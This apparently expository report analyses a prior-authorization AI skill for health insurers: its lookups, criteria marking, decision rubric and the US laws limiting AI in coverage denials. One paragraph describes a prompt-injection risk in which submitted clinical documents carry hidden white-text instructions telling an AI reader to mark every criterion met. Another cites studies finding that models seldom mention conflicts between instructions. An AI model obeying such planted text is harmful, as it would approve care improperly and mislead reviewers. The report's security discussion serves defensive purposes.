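No connector covers CPT or HCPCS codes, so Claude looks them up one at a time on the CMS website's search page for the Physician Fee Schedule, Medicare's price list for physicians' services. Claude checks whether each code is active and what it stands for.

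If a code isn't on Medicare's price list for physicians' services, Claude reports it as invalid and, under the default rubric, pends the request. This should work for a biopsy, which a physician performs, but a valid code for a drug, laboratory test or piece of equipment may be missing because Medicare pays for many of these under other price lists. The clinic would then get a letter asking it to correct a code that was already right. When Claude gives "Not found in CMS Fee Schedule" as the reason, the reviewer should look the code up elsewhere before sending that letter.

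The lookup also depends on a public web page that CMS can redesign at any time. If Claude suddenly rejects every code, a change to the page is a more likely cause than errors in the requests. Anthropic's instructions include a place for a custom procedure code connector, which a payer could use to link Claude to the code files in its own claims system.

### Tool names

The stage-one instructions name seven connector tools. In November 2026, none of these names was listed on the pages in Anthropic's connector directory for its coverage connector, its ICD-10 connector or the provider registry (Anthropic's *NPI Registry*).

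| Task | Name in the skill | Closest tool in the directory |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a provider | `npi_lookup_provider` | `npi_lookup` |
| Verify credentials | `npi_verify_credentials` | `npi_lookup`, which returns credentials as the provider reported them |
| Validate diagnosis codes | `icd10_validate` | `validate_code` |
| Get a code's description | `icd10_get_details` | `lookup_code` |
| Search diagnosis codes | `icd10_search_codes` | `search_diagnosis_by_description` |
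| Search all coverage policies | `cms_search_all` | `search_ncds`, `search_lcds` and `search_articles` |
| Open a local policy | `cms_lcd_details` | None |

Most of the differences are probably harmless. Claude can see which tools a connector offers, so it should have no trouble using `npi_lookup` in place of `npi_lookup_provider`. Some will slow Claude down a little. For example, the instructions tell Claude to validate all the diagnosis codes in one call, but *ICD-10 Codes Connector* describes a tool that checks one code at a time, so Claude may have to call it repeatedly. Claude will also have to run three coverage searches instead of one.

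The last row is more serious because, without a tool that opens local policies, Claude may write criteria from its training. Anthropic forbids Claude to make up data when a lookup fails, but it may not treat criteria from its training as made up. The reviewer should open the policy and check that it contains the criteria in Claude's report.

Before using the skill on real requests, a payer should replace the old tool names and specify where Claude should look for local policies. Both changes require only text edits.

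### Extracting the clinical facts

After the lookups, Claude reads the clinical documents and pulls out the main complaint, the diagnoses and signs of their severity, the medical history, earlier treatments and their results, test and examination findings with dates, and the doctor's reasoning. In the lung case, the most important findings are the nodule's size, its growth and the PET result.

The order of the steps can cause Claude to miss evidence. Anthropic advises Claude to concentrate on the facts relevant to the policy, but Claude doesn't retrieve the detailed criteria until the next step. Suppose a policy requires the doctor to have considered whether the patient could tolerate a collapsed lung, a known complication of lung biopsies. If Claude left this out when it summarized the notes, it may report the evidence as missing even though the notes contain it. Claude can go back to the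 documents, but its instructions are to search the data it has already extracted. A payer could avoid this problem by putting the policy step first.

Claude also scores its confidence in the extraction by averaging the confidence scores for the individual items. If the average falls below 60 percent, Claude warns the reviewer, lists the weak areas and asks whether to continue, request more documents or stop.

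These scores shouldn't carry much weight. Claude assigns them itself, and Anthropic provides no scale or worked examples of what a 60 or a 90 means. An average can also hide a low score. Suppose Claude scores each of the seven kinds of information, giving 90 to six of them and 20 to the test findings. The average is 80, so Claude gives no warning, even though the case for a biopsy depends on those findings. And a wrong fact can get a high score, for instance if Claude clearly reads a measurement, but from another patient's scan.

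*Automate Prior Authorization with AI Agents* (Mukherjee, Craft-Goins and Borellis, 2026) describes a similar template for payers from Microsoft. Its confidence score is weighted 40 percent on coverage criteria, 30 percent on clinical extraction, 20 percent on a check of the paperwork and 10 percent on the policy match. If the extraction scored 20 and everything else 100, the total would be 76, which would look reassuring despite the poor extraction. Because the template states its weights, a reviewer can trace a low total to its cause, but the formula can't correct a poor score that goes into it.

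The documents can also contain planted instructions, such as a line in white type that tells an AI reader to mark every criterion as met. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *prior-auth-review-skill* (2026), a security audit from February, rated the skill safe overall and this risk low. But it noted that the skill has no markers to separate submitted documents from Claude's instructions, and that Claude can write files and use the network while it works. Anthropic guarded against this risk more carefully in its later skill for hospital records, where a worker without tools reads the notes. The risk seems greater for a payer than the audit's rating implies, because the people who send the documents want the request approved.

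### Marking the criteria

Claude now takes the criteria from the policy one by one and looks for evidence on each. It marks a criterion MET, NOT_MET or INSUFFICIENT, lists the evidence, adds a short explanation and gives another confidence score. *Subskill 1* includes one completed criterion for the lung case:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Imaging findings suggest need for tissue diagnosis |
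| Status | MET |
| Evidence | 1.2 cm nodule in the right upper lobe on CT; growth from 8 to 12 mm over six months; maximum PET uptake value of 4.2 |
| Explanation | The growth pattern is highly suspicious for cancer |
| Confidence | 95 |

The conclusion is reasonable. If the nodule is roughly round, growing from 8 to 12 mm across brings it to about 3.4 times its original volume (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), which is fast enough growth to worry a doctor. The PET value is also above 2.5, which doctors have often used as a rough threshold for suspicion, although infections and inflammation can raise it too.

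The sources of the facts are harder to check because the entry doesn't give a document or page for any of them. None of the five sample files appears from its title to be a PET report, so the value of 4.2 must be in the doctor's notes or another document. Measuring growth takes two scans, but the sample has only one CT report, which may compare the nodule with an earlier image. A reviewer who wants to verify these numbers has to search the packet for them. A payer could avoid this search by adding a field for the source and page of each fact, which is probably the most useful change it could make to this part of the skill.

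Anthropic also doesn't define the difference between NOT_MET and INSUFFICIENT. The natural reading is that NOT_MET applies when the record contradicts a criterion, and INSUFFICIENT when the record doesn't address it. For example, if a policy requires adequate lung function before a biopsy, the criterion would be NOT_MET if breathing tests showed very poor function and INSUFFICIENT if the packet had no breathing tests. Claude pends the request either way under the default rubric, but a payer that turns on automatic denials would be relying on a distinction that Claude has to work out for itself.

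Some policies accept any one of several conditions, and Claude has to preserve the "or" when it turns the text into separate criteria. If it treats three alternatives as three requirements, it will report that a patient who qualifies met only one out of three. Claude also extracts exclusions from the policy, but the assessment file has no field for them, so a reviewer who reads only the assessment won't know about an exclusion unless Claude writes it down as a criterion.

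### Gaps, codes and the audit document

After marking the criteria, Claude reads the rubric and makes its recommendation. It then writes an audit document that covers the patient, provider, service, policy, evidence for each criterion, code check results, reasons for the recommendation and data sources. The document begins with a warning that it is an AI-assisted draft that a person must review.

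Only after this does Claude run two further checks, and it's hard to see why Anthropic put them so late.

In the first, Claude compares the documents the policy requires with what it found in the packet. It labels each gap as critical or not and drafts a specific request to the provider. If the policy called for the earlier CT report, for example, Claude could ask for the scan on which the nodule measured 8 mm. Anthropic doesn't list which gaps are critical, so Claude decides. Because Claude again searches the data it extracted, it may ask for something the clinic has already sent. The reviewer should look through the packet before sending the request, since each unnecessary request adds to the clinic's paperwork and the patient's wait.

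In the other check, Claude compares the diagnosis codes on the request with those the policy covers. Suppose the request lists R91.1 for the nodule and J44.9 for chronic lung disease, and the policy covers only R91.1. Claude would report R91.1 as a match and J44.9 as a secondary code. The policy doesn't need to cover J44.9, because the nodule is the reason for the biopsy.

Suppose the policy covers neither code. The instructions include a step for confirming that the main diagnosis is covered, but no step for what to do if it isn't. Claude has already made its recommendation by this point, and the *Prior Authorization Decision Rubric* has no rule for a valid code that the policy doesn't cover. Unless Claude treated the diagnosis as one of the criteria, it could recommend approval and then display a mismatch. The assessment file also has no field for the mismatch.

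This check also assumes that a local policy lists the covered diagnosis codes. Those lists are mostly in the billing articles, so Claude usually has nothing to compare the codes with unless it searches the articles too.

Moving both checks ahead of the recommendation would solve most of this. It would also fix the audit document, where Claude fills in the section on missing documents before checking whether any are missing.

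At the end of stage one, Claude saves the request, the clinical facts, the policy, each criterion and the recommendation, with its reasons and any gaps, in the assessment file. The file is in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read, so a payer could load the results into its own review system. Claude then displays a summary and asks whether to go on to stage two.

### The decision and the letter

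Stage two begins when Claude presents its recommendation to a professional reviewer. According to Anthropic's README, the reviewer has to confirm, reject or override it before anything becomes final. A reviewer who overrides it must document the justification.

The safeguard is a set of written instructions to Claude. The skill has no separate system that blocks a letter until a clinician signs in, and Claude can't tell whether the person who types "confirm" is a physician, a nurse or a clerk. A payer that wants to guarantee clinician approval has to build that check into the system that sends the letters.

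If the reviewer approves the biopsy, Claude produces an authorization number, the dates the approval is valid, and any limits on it. If the reviewer pends the request, the letter lists the documents the clinic should send and the deadline. For a denial, the main file calls for specific reasons, references to the policy and an explanation of the right to appeal. Claude saves the letter as a plain text file and records the decision in a second JSON file.

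None of the skill's three connectors links Claude to the payer's claims system, so an authorization number that Claude makes up won't match any record there. The hospital could perform the biopsy, put the number on its bill and have the payer refuse the claim. The payer should issue the number and the validity dates, which depend on its rules, from its own system and have Claude copy them into the letter.

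An override can also leave the files inconsistent. Claude writes the audit document, including a decision, in stage one, before the reviewer has decided anything. Anthropic lists only the letter and the decision record as the output of stage two. If Claude recommends approving the biopsy and the reviewer pends it to find out which procedure the doctor intends, the audit document may still show an approval. The reviewer should have Claude update it before filing the case so that a later auditor doesn't find it contradicting the letter.

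## Setting the rules for approving, pending and denying

Claude bases its recommendation on the rubric, a 75-line text file that a payer can edit. Anthropic calls the default policy "Lenient Mode". Its stated goal is to ask for more information instead of denying a request, and to approve only when the evidence is clear.

### The default rules

| What Claude finds | Recommendation | What Claude asks for |
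|---|---|---|
| Provider's NPI not verified | Pend | Proof of the provider's credentials |
| Invalid CPT, HCPCS or ICD-10 code | Pend | A corrected or clarified code |
| No coverage policy | Pend or continue | Possibly a manual search for a policy |
| Required criterion NOT_MET | Pend | More clinical documentation |
| Required criterion INSUFFICIENT | Pend | The specific missing document |
| Unclear result | Pend | Not specified |
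| All required criteria MET | Approve | Nothing |

Claude checks the provider first, then the codes, then the criteria. It therefore pends a request with a mistyped NPI even if the patient meets every criterion. The *Prior Authorization Decision Rubric* doesn't specify whether Claude should stop at the first problem. If Claude does stop there, a clinic could correct its NPI and then get a second letter about a diagnosis code. A payer can avoid this by adding an instruction to list every problem in one letter.

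The rule for a missing policy appears in the table but not in the ordered steps, and its wording, "pend or continue", leaves the choice open. If the review continues, Claude can recommend approval because the patient meets criteria that Claude supplied itself. It would be safer to pend these requests until someone at the payer finds written criteria.

The rubric also sets no minimum confidence for an approval. A criterion that Claude marks MET with a score of 55 counts as much as one with a score of 95. In *Subskill 1*, Anthropic asks Claude to flag borderline cases for human review, but doesn't define "borderline".

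### Strict mode

To turn on strict mode, a payer changes "PENDING" to "DENY" in the table for unverified providers, invalid codes and criteria that are NOT_MET. Requests with insufficient evidence are still pended. Anthropic then tells the payer to replace the third ordered step with text that restates the new denial rules.

A payer that follows these directions exactly will end up with a contradictory rubric, because the first two steps, which cover the provider and the codes, still call for pending. For a mistyped NPI, for example, step one would call for a pend, but the table and step three would call for a denial. The payer should rewrite all three steps, as well as the heading and goal at the top, which would otherwise still describe a lenient policy.

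The stage-one instructions also need editing, because they contain three error messages stating that a request will be pended for an unverified provider or an invalid code. In strict mode, a reviewer could read one of these messages, choose to continue, and then see a recommendation to deny the request.

### What a reviewer may override

The rubric lists four changes that a reviewer can make to Claude's recommendation:

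- Pend to approve, if the provider has sent sufficient documents
- Pend to deny, with a clinical justification
- Approve to deny, with a justification
- Approve to pend, with a justification

None of the listed overrides starts from a denial. This makes no difference in the default mode, where Claude never recommends denial, but in strict mode a reviewer who spots a mistaken denial has no listed way to reverse it. Anthropic promises in the README that reviewers can override any recommendation, so it probably wrote the list with only the default mode in mind. A payer should add overrides from deny to approve and from deny to pend before turning on strict mode.

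The first override is also too narrow. Without any new documents, a reviewer might find the missing evidence in the original packet or discover that Claude rejected a valid code. The rubric doesn't specify who may override a recommendation, either. A payer could, for example, let any reviewer change a pend to an approval but let only a clinician change it to a denial.

### The conflicting summary in the main file

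The summary in Anthropic's main instruction file contradicts the defaults in the rubric and the README. It lists unverified providers, invalid codes and NOT_MET criteria as grounds for automatic denial, as if the strict rules were in force. Vibe Index dates the skill's last update to January 2026, so Anthropic doesn't appear to have corrected the summary.

The main file also describes the rubric as containing pseudocode and an auto-approval mode, but the published rubric has neither, which suggests that Anthropic simplified the rubric without updating the main file.

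Under the stage-one instructions, Claude must follow the rubric and must not use "outdated/hardcoded decision logic". But Claude already has the summary about automatic denials in its context when it reaches the rubric.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, measured how much such contradictions matter. They found at least one contradiction in 67.4 percent of 488 skills from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They then built 49 tasks around individual contradictions and gave AI models either the original skill or a repaired one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now outdated model, passed 74 percent of the checks with the original skills and 88 percent with the repaired ones. In 30 percent of runs, it failed because it followed the faulty material. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did best when the models had no skill, failed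 this way in 12 percent of runs.

The study shows that a contradiction between files can change the result. But the researchers designed the tasks to trigger the faults, so 30 percent is not an estimate of how often Claude would wrongly recommend denial. A current Claude model would also presumably handle the mismatch better than Haiku 4.5 did.

It's hard to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models, but not Claude. When both instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, the range was 23 to 63 percent. Claude reads the main file and the rubric separately, so order alone doesn't determine which it will follow. A partly edited strict rubric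 is more like the single-message case, because the table and the steps are in one file. If Claude behaves like the models in the study, it would usually follow the table, which comes first.

Telling a model which instruction has priority does not fully solve the problem either. Laddha and colleagues also labelled instructions with priority levels, and no model reliably followed even a two-level ranking in 95 percent of replies.

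The reviewer may never learn that there was a conflict, since at most 2.92 percent of replies in the same study flagged it or hedged. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), Lee, Kum and colleagues gave five small and mid-size models pairs of opposing roles, such as buyer and seller. The models acknowledged a conflict 72 percent of the time when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but explicitly mentioned it in only 22 percent of their answers to ordinary tasks. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports a similar gap, including for proprietary models that were good at detecting conflicts. A payer could therefore ask Claude to check the skill for contradictions before using it, instead of expecting Claude to mention them during a review.

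The payer can fix this simply by deleting the summary from the main file and leaving a sentence that refers Claude to the rubric. It shouldn't wait for Anthropic to fix the file, since *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, 2026) found that faults in skills' main files rarely disappear as the skills evolve. More than 99 percent of the files in that study broke at least one guideline for writing them.

After editing the files, the payer should test them with packets that each contain one known fault, such as an inactive NPI or a retired code. It should run each packet several times, because Claude may follow the rubric in one run and the summary in another.

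### An invented example with 1,000 requests

Suppose a payer receives 1,000 requests and Claude sorts every one correctly. In this invented example, 600 meet every criterion, 250 lack evidence, 100 fail a criterion, and 50 have a problem with a code or the provider's NPI.

| Group | Requests | Default mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all criteria | 600 | Approve | Approve |
| Lacks evidence | 250 | Pend | Pend |
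| Fails a criterion | 100 | Pend | Deny |
| Code or provider fault | 50 | Pend | Deny |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **600 approvals, 400 pends** | **600 approvals, 250 pends, 150 denials** |

The modes differ only in how they treat the last two groups. Strict mode does not catch weak requests that Claude wrongly marks as meeting the criteria, so a payer worried about improper approvals would need to check the 600.

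Strict mode does make another kind of mistake more harmful. Suppose Claude marks 25 of the 250 requests that lack evidence as NOT_MET instead of INSUFFICIENT. In the default mode, Claude still pends them, though the letters may ask for the wrong documents. In strict mode, denials rise from 150 to 175, and the 25 additional patients are denied because of a missing document.

### Pending or denying

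The main advantage of pending a request is that a mistake by Claude doesn't immediately lead to a refusal of care. The clinic can send a missing report or correct a typing error while the request is still open.

The default mode causes delay and extra work. In the example, it produces 400 letters, and each clinic has to find out what the payer wants and reply. The letters may well lead to approval for the 250 requests without enough evidence, but more documents probably won't help the 100 that fail a criterion.

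Suppose a policy requires a failed course of physical therapy before a knee replacement, and the surgeon writes in the notes that the patient had none because a recent stroke made it unsafe. Claude marks the criterion NOT_MET and asks for more documentation. The surgeon has no therapy records to send, and if Claude reviews the same notes again, it will reach the same result.

The rubric has no rule for ending this cycle, so in the default mode a human reviewer has to either approve the request or override the pend with a denial. The reviewer has to act in time, since the law limits how long many payers can take.

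Strict mode gives a faster answer. If a patient clearly doesn't qualify, a prompt denial may be better than a series of letters, because the denial explains how to appeal, and the patient can't appeal while the request is pending. Anthropic still requires a person to confirm the denial, although a busy reviewer may simply accept Claude's recommendation.

The case for strict mode is weakest for the 50 requests with a code or provider fault. The fault may be a mistyped digit, which has nothing to do with whether the patient needs the treatment. Sometimes the clinic has made no mistake and Claude rejects a valid drug code that isn't on Medicare's price list for physicians' services, so in strict mode Claude's error leads to a recommendation to deny.

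Appeals would correct only some of these denials. AcademyHealth reports that patients and providers appeal about one in nine Medicare Advantage denials. At that rate, they would appeal about 6 of the 50. Some clinics would instead correct the fault and submit a new request, but the patient would still have to wait.

Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, call for stronger vetting and monitoring so that AI tools don't entrench incentives "to deny or delay treatment". A payer that monitors only its denials would miss the delays, so it should also track how long requests stay pended and how many of those are approved without new evidence, since those patients may have waited unnecessarily.

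### Sending unmet criteria to a clinician

A payer could instead have Claude refer every request that fails a criterion to a clinician, without recommending a denial. In the knee replacement case, the clinician could call the surgeon and decide whether the stroke justifies an exception.

Some payers already work this way with human reviewers. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Prior authorization reviews*, a first reviewer who can't approve a request forwards it to a physician, pharmacist or psychiatrist, who may consult the referring doctor. But Kaiser Permanente warns that a lack of supporting documents may lead to a denial.

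Priority Health's *We're updating our processes for inpatient acute authorizations* describes another safeguard. When a request for inpatient care doesn't meet the criteria, the insurer says it intends to deny the request and offers the doctor a peer-to-peer review. This gives the doctor a chance to respond before the denial, though the time to accept is short and the insurer tries to call out-of-network providers only once.

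For the skill, the rules could look like this:

| What Claude finds | Action |
|---|---|
| All required criteria MET | Recommend approval |
| Code or provider fault | Have staff check it, then pend if the clinic must correct it |
| Criterion INSUFFICIENT | Pend once, then refer to a clinician if the reply doesn't settle it |
| Criterion NOT_MET | Refer to a clinician |
| No coverage policy | Refer to staff who can find written criteria |

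In the example, this gives 600 recommended approvals, up to 300 pends and 100 referrals. If a clinician needs 20 minutes for each referral, the 100 cases take about 33 hours. Also sending the clinician all 250 requests that lack evidence would raise the total to about 117 hours. Much of that time would go to packets that are only missing a document, so it makes sense to ask the clinic for the document first.

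This design takes more editing than strict mode. The skill's files allow only three outcomes, so the payer would have to add referral as a fourth outcome in the rubric, the assessment file and the stage-two instructions. If the payer used "PENDING" for referrals instead, Claude would write the clinic a letter asking for documents that nobody needs.

Referral also works only if the clinician actually reviews the case. Claude should provide the criterion, the evidence that the patient does or doesn't meet it, and the pages where that evidence appears, so that the clinician can judge the case without starting from a suggested denial.

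For most payers, this seems a better choice than strict mode. Clinicians spend some time on the 100 requests that fail a criterion, but clerical errors don't become denials, and patients with unusual circumstances get a decision from someone who can make an exception.

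## Meeting the legal limits on AI in coverage decisions

A payer can legally have Claude read a request, look up the policy and draft a recommendation, but Medicare Advantage rules and the laws of about a dozen states require a clinician to make or review any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Most of these rules and laws do not restrict approvals. Federal deadlines and some state laws also restrict pends, which hold a request without approving or refusing it.

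The patient's type of plan determines which rules apply. Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules, while state insurance laws generally apply to Medicaid managed care and state-regulated commercial plans, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). States can't regulate employers' self-insured plans, law professor Daniel Schwarcz notes in a PYMNTS article. An insurer that runs all of these has to record the plan type for each request, but the prior authorization skill doesn't ask for it.

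### Medicare Advantage

Under 42 CFR 422.101, a Medicare Advantage plan must decide medical necessity from the individual patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. 42 CFR 422.566 requires a physician or another appropriate health professional with expertise in the relevant field to review the case before the plan denies care as medically unnecessary.

CMS explained in a February 2024 memo how these rules apply to algorithms. Plans may use software, including AI, to help make coverage decisions, but they remain responsible for whether each decision follows the rules. In CMS's example, a plan may consult a tool's prediction of how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving the hospital, but it can't end coverage on that basis without looking at the patient's current condition. CMS also wrote that plans can't use algorithms to shift coverage criteria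 over time or to apply internal criteria they haven't made public.

Claude usually compares one patient's notes with a published policy, which fits the memo better than a prediction based on other patients. When Claude finds no policy, it offers a general review, which is harder to defend because the plan would have published none of the criteria.

RISE notes that CMS declined to add more restrictions on AI in its Medicare Advantage rule for 2026 and left the subject to future rulemaking. As of May 2026, Congress had not passed any significant law on AI in healthcare, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

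### Deadlines and pends

The seven-day limit for standard requests comes from the federal interoperability rule of January 2024, which also requires the new interfaces in 2027. For Medicare Advantage, the 72-hour limit for urgent requests comes from an older regulation. *Prior Authorization in Medicaid* (Vanneman, 2025) explains that the new deadlines also cover Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program. Vanneman, who cites the rule section by section, finds no deadline for plans sold on the insurance marketplaces, which is consistent with CMS's fact sheet. AcademyHealth, however, says the deadlines cover those plans too.

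Pending a request does not pause the decision deadline in any of these programs. For Medicaid, states may allow the payer up to 14 more days if it has a good reason, such as missing documents. The payer must tell the patient the reason and how to appeal. Medicare Advantage has a stricter rule, 42 CFR 422.568, which allows the extra 14 days only if the patient asks for them or the delay serves the patient's interest, such as when the plan is waiting for evidence from an out-of-network provider that could change a decision to deny. Waiting for a report that an in-network clinic forgot to attach normally doesn't qualify.

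Suppose an in-network surgeon's request for a knee replacement reaches a Medicare Advantage plan on 1 March. The decision is due by 8 March. If the plan pends the request on 3 March and gives the surgeon ten days to send the physical therapy notes, it will miss the deadline. Missing it counts as a denial, which the patient can appeal. The plan therefore has to give the surgeon only two or three days to send the notes, and have a clinician ready to decide on the 8th with or without them.

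Self-insured employer plans follow a Labor Department rule instead. They generally have 15 days to decide a non-urgent request, and that period can pause while they wait for information they asked for.

Payers under the interoperability rule must also publish figures each year by 31 March. These include the shares of requests approved and denied, the average and median time to a decision, and the percentage of requests approved after the deadline was extended. If a payer pends requests too often, the effect may therefore appear in its published figures. But the figures combine all services, so they can hide long delays for an uncommon one.

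Since January 2026, these payers have also had to give the provider a specific reason for each denial. Vanneman writes that many earlier notices gave only "not medically necessary" or "criteria not met" as the reason. CMS expects enough detail for the provider to choose between resubmitting, trying another treatment and appealing. For the knee patient, a useful reason would be that the policy requires a failed course of physical therapy and the notes don't mention one. The rule created no new penalties, so CMS has to enforce it with its existing powers in each program.

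### What states let AI decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care based solely on AI and requires a licensed clinician to determine medical necessity. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) discusses the law among the early state responses. Lawmakers elsewhere have since passed similar limits.

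Texas went further with SB 815, which forbids the use of an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", according to the text quoted by the American Medical Association. "Partly" could well cover a denial that Claude recommends and a reviewer then confirms. The law allows AI for administrative support and fraud detection. WEDI (2025), a health data industry group, describes SB 815 more narrowly, grouping it with the laws of Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska as bans on AI as the sole decision-maker.

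The table compares the laws that limit AI in prior authorization, based mostly on summaries by lawyers and industry groups. "Not barred" means the summaries mention no requirement for a person to approve.

| State and law | In force from | May AI deny alone? | May AI approve alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | No | Unclear |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | No, and it may not take part | Not barred |
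| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | No | Not barred |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | No | Probably |
| Washington, SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | No | Not barred |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | No | Not barred |
| Iowa, HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | No | Not barred |
| Minnesota | 25 August 2026 | No | Not barred |
| Alabama, SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | No | Probably |
| Colorado, HB 1139 | 1 January 2027 | No | Not barred |
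| Georgia, SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | No | Probably |
| Utah, SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | No | Not barred |

California is unclear because an approval is arguably also a determination of medical necessity, which the law reserves for clinicians. The other entries are doubtful because the summaries differ. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) reports that in Alabama AI can't be the sole maker of "coverage decisions". RISE describes Georgia's law in similar terms, and Mondaq does the same for Nebraska's. Read literally, this wording would rule out automatic approvals.

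However, Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes the Alabama and Georgia laws as limits on denials and other adverse decisions. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes Georgia's law the same way and adds that it expressly lets AI participate in decisions. This seems the better reading, but a payer should have a lawyer check the statutes before automating approvals in either state.

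Iowa's law is the clearest about what AI may do. A payer can use AI for the initial review of a request, but not as the sole basis for a decision to deny, delay or downgrade care on grounds of medical necessity. California's and Washington's laws also cover delay. A payer could therefore break these laws without denying any requests if it let Claude, by itself, send pend letters that delayed care over a question of medical necessity.

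Some states also regulate how the clinician decides. In Utah, the person who denies a request must exercise independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. In Washington, the reviewer must consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1139* (2026) requires the reviewer to be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues. Arizona requires a review before an insurer denies a service on medical necessity, and one supporter of the bill told Fox News that the decision "must come from a licensed physician". Schwarcz notes that many state bills require a human sign-off without specifying how thorough the review must be, which will make them hard to enforce.

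The laws also create paperwork for the payer:

- Washington requires payers to tell the patient and the provider the credentials of the clinician behind each denial, and to report each year what percentage of denials AI aided.
- Iowa requires a written explanation that names the criteria, and a statement of the reviewer's qualifications for the provider.
- Minnesota and Utah require disclosure of AI use to the state and to patients, and Alabama to patients.
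- Maryland has required quarterly reports of adverse decisions since June 2026, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase.

Illinois and Indiana passed laws on a different problem, payers using AI to change claims to cheaper codes. Both laws require human review, Indiana's since July 2026 and Illinois's from 2028.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Nobody has yet overridden these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome and told the Commerce Department to list such laws by March 2026. Commerce still hadn't published the list when Manatt Health reviewed the situation in July.

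The Justice Department had acted only once by then, in April, when it joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's general AI law. A court halted enforcement of that law, and in May the legislature replaced it with a narrower one that exempts most organizations subject to HIPAA. The dispute did not involve HB 1139, Colorado's law on coverage decisions.

A bipartisan draft bill from June would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but it expressly exempts laws on how people use AI, so it wouldn't affect state limits on AI in coverage decisions. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would override state AI laws more broadly. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School told PYMNTS that Congress, not the administration, generally has the power to override state laws. AHIP, the insurers' association, wants a "consistent, national approach". For now, a payer has to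 follow the law of each state where it operates.

### Medicare's own test of AI review

CMS is also testing AI in prior authorization. Under its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model, private technology companies review requests for selected services in traditional Medicare, including epidural steroid injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. CMS started the model in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and plans to run it until the end of 2031.

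A provider can request approval in advance, or perform the service and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. If the company refuses, Medicare's regional contractor denies the claim, and the usual appeals are available. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's watchdog agency, explains that CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. CMS pays its regional contractors only for the cost of their reviews.

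CMS added several safeguards to offset the incentive to deny requests. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that a human clinician must review every denial, that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and that poor quality scores reduce its pay. In July, CMS also began to exempt providers who had made at least ten requests and had at least 90 percent of them approved, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026).

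The model has reduced use of the targeted services. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Use of epidural steroid injections fell 7 percent in the six states and rose 14 percent elsewhere. Use of the other targeted services fell 22 percent, compared with 4 percent elsewhere. There was no significant change in use of services that CMS had planned to include but had not yet added, which suggests that the reviews caused the drop.

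The study could not determine whether patients needed the care they didn't get. The effect shrank between the first quarter and the second. Some of the early drop may have reflected a backlog, since several of the companies were struggling to issue decisions at all.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued and obtained letters that CMS sent in February and March. In them, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. Some had waited 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three. CMS had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Providers in Washington complained of blank or incomplete letters from Virtix Health, and Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for opening its portal in Ohio. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said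 the faults were technical and hadn't affected its clinical reviews.

Hanson points out that these letters don't show whether anyone lost necessary care. But there is some evidence of delay. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals by the state hospital association, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two weeks.

The Texas figures are the most useful for a payer designing its own process. About 62 percent of requests there were approved initially, and 84 percent were approved after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had failed the first review. A payer that turned those first results into denials would have wrongly refused more than half of those requests, by its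 own physicians' standards. The figures cover one state and a short period, and CMS chose services it already suspected of overuse, so other payers' rates will differ.

Doctors and patients describe the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) cites delays, denials and reports of patient harm, and calls for stronger limits on automated government decisions. EFF also objects that the public knows little about the AI systems the companies use.

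CMS replies that the model doesn't change what Medicare covers, that it penalizes companies for inappropriate denials and that patients can still appeal. It also says that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*.

GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the model to Congress before starting it. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. A Senate attempt to repeal the model failed 46 to 50 in July. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but Congress left the ban out of the temporary spending law, which expires on 11 December 2026.

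### Lawsuits over earlier algorithms

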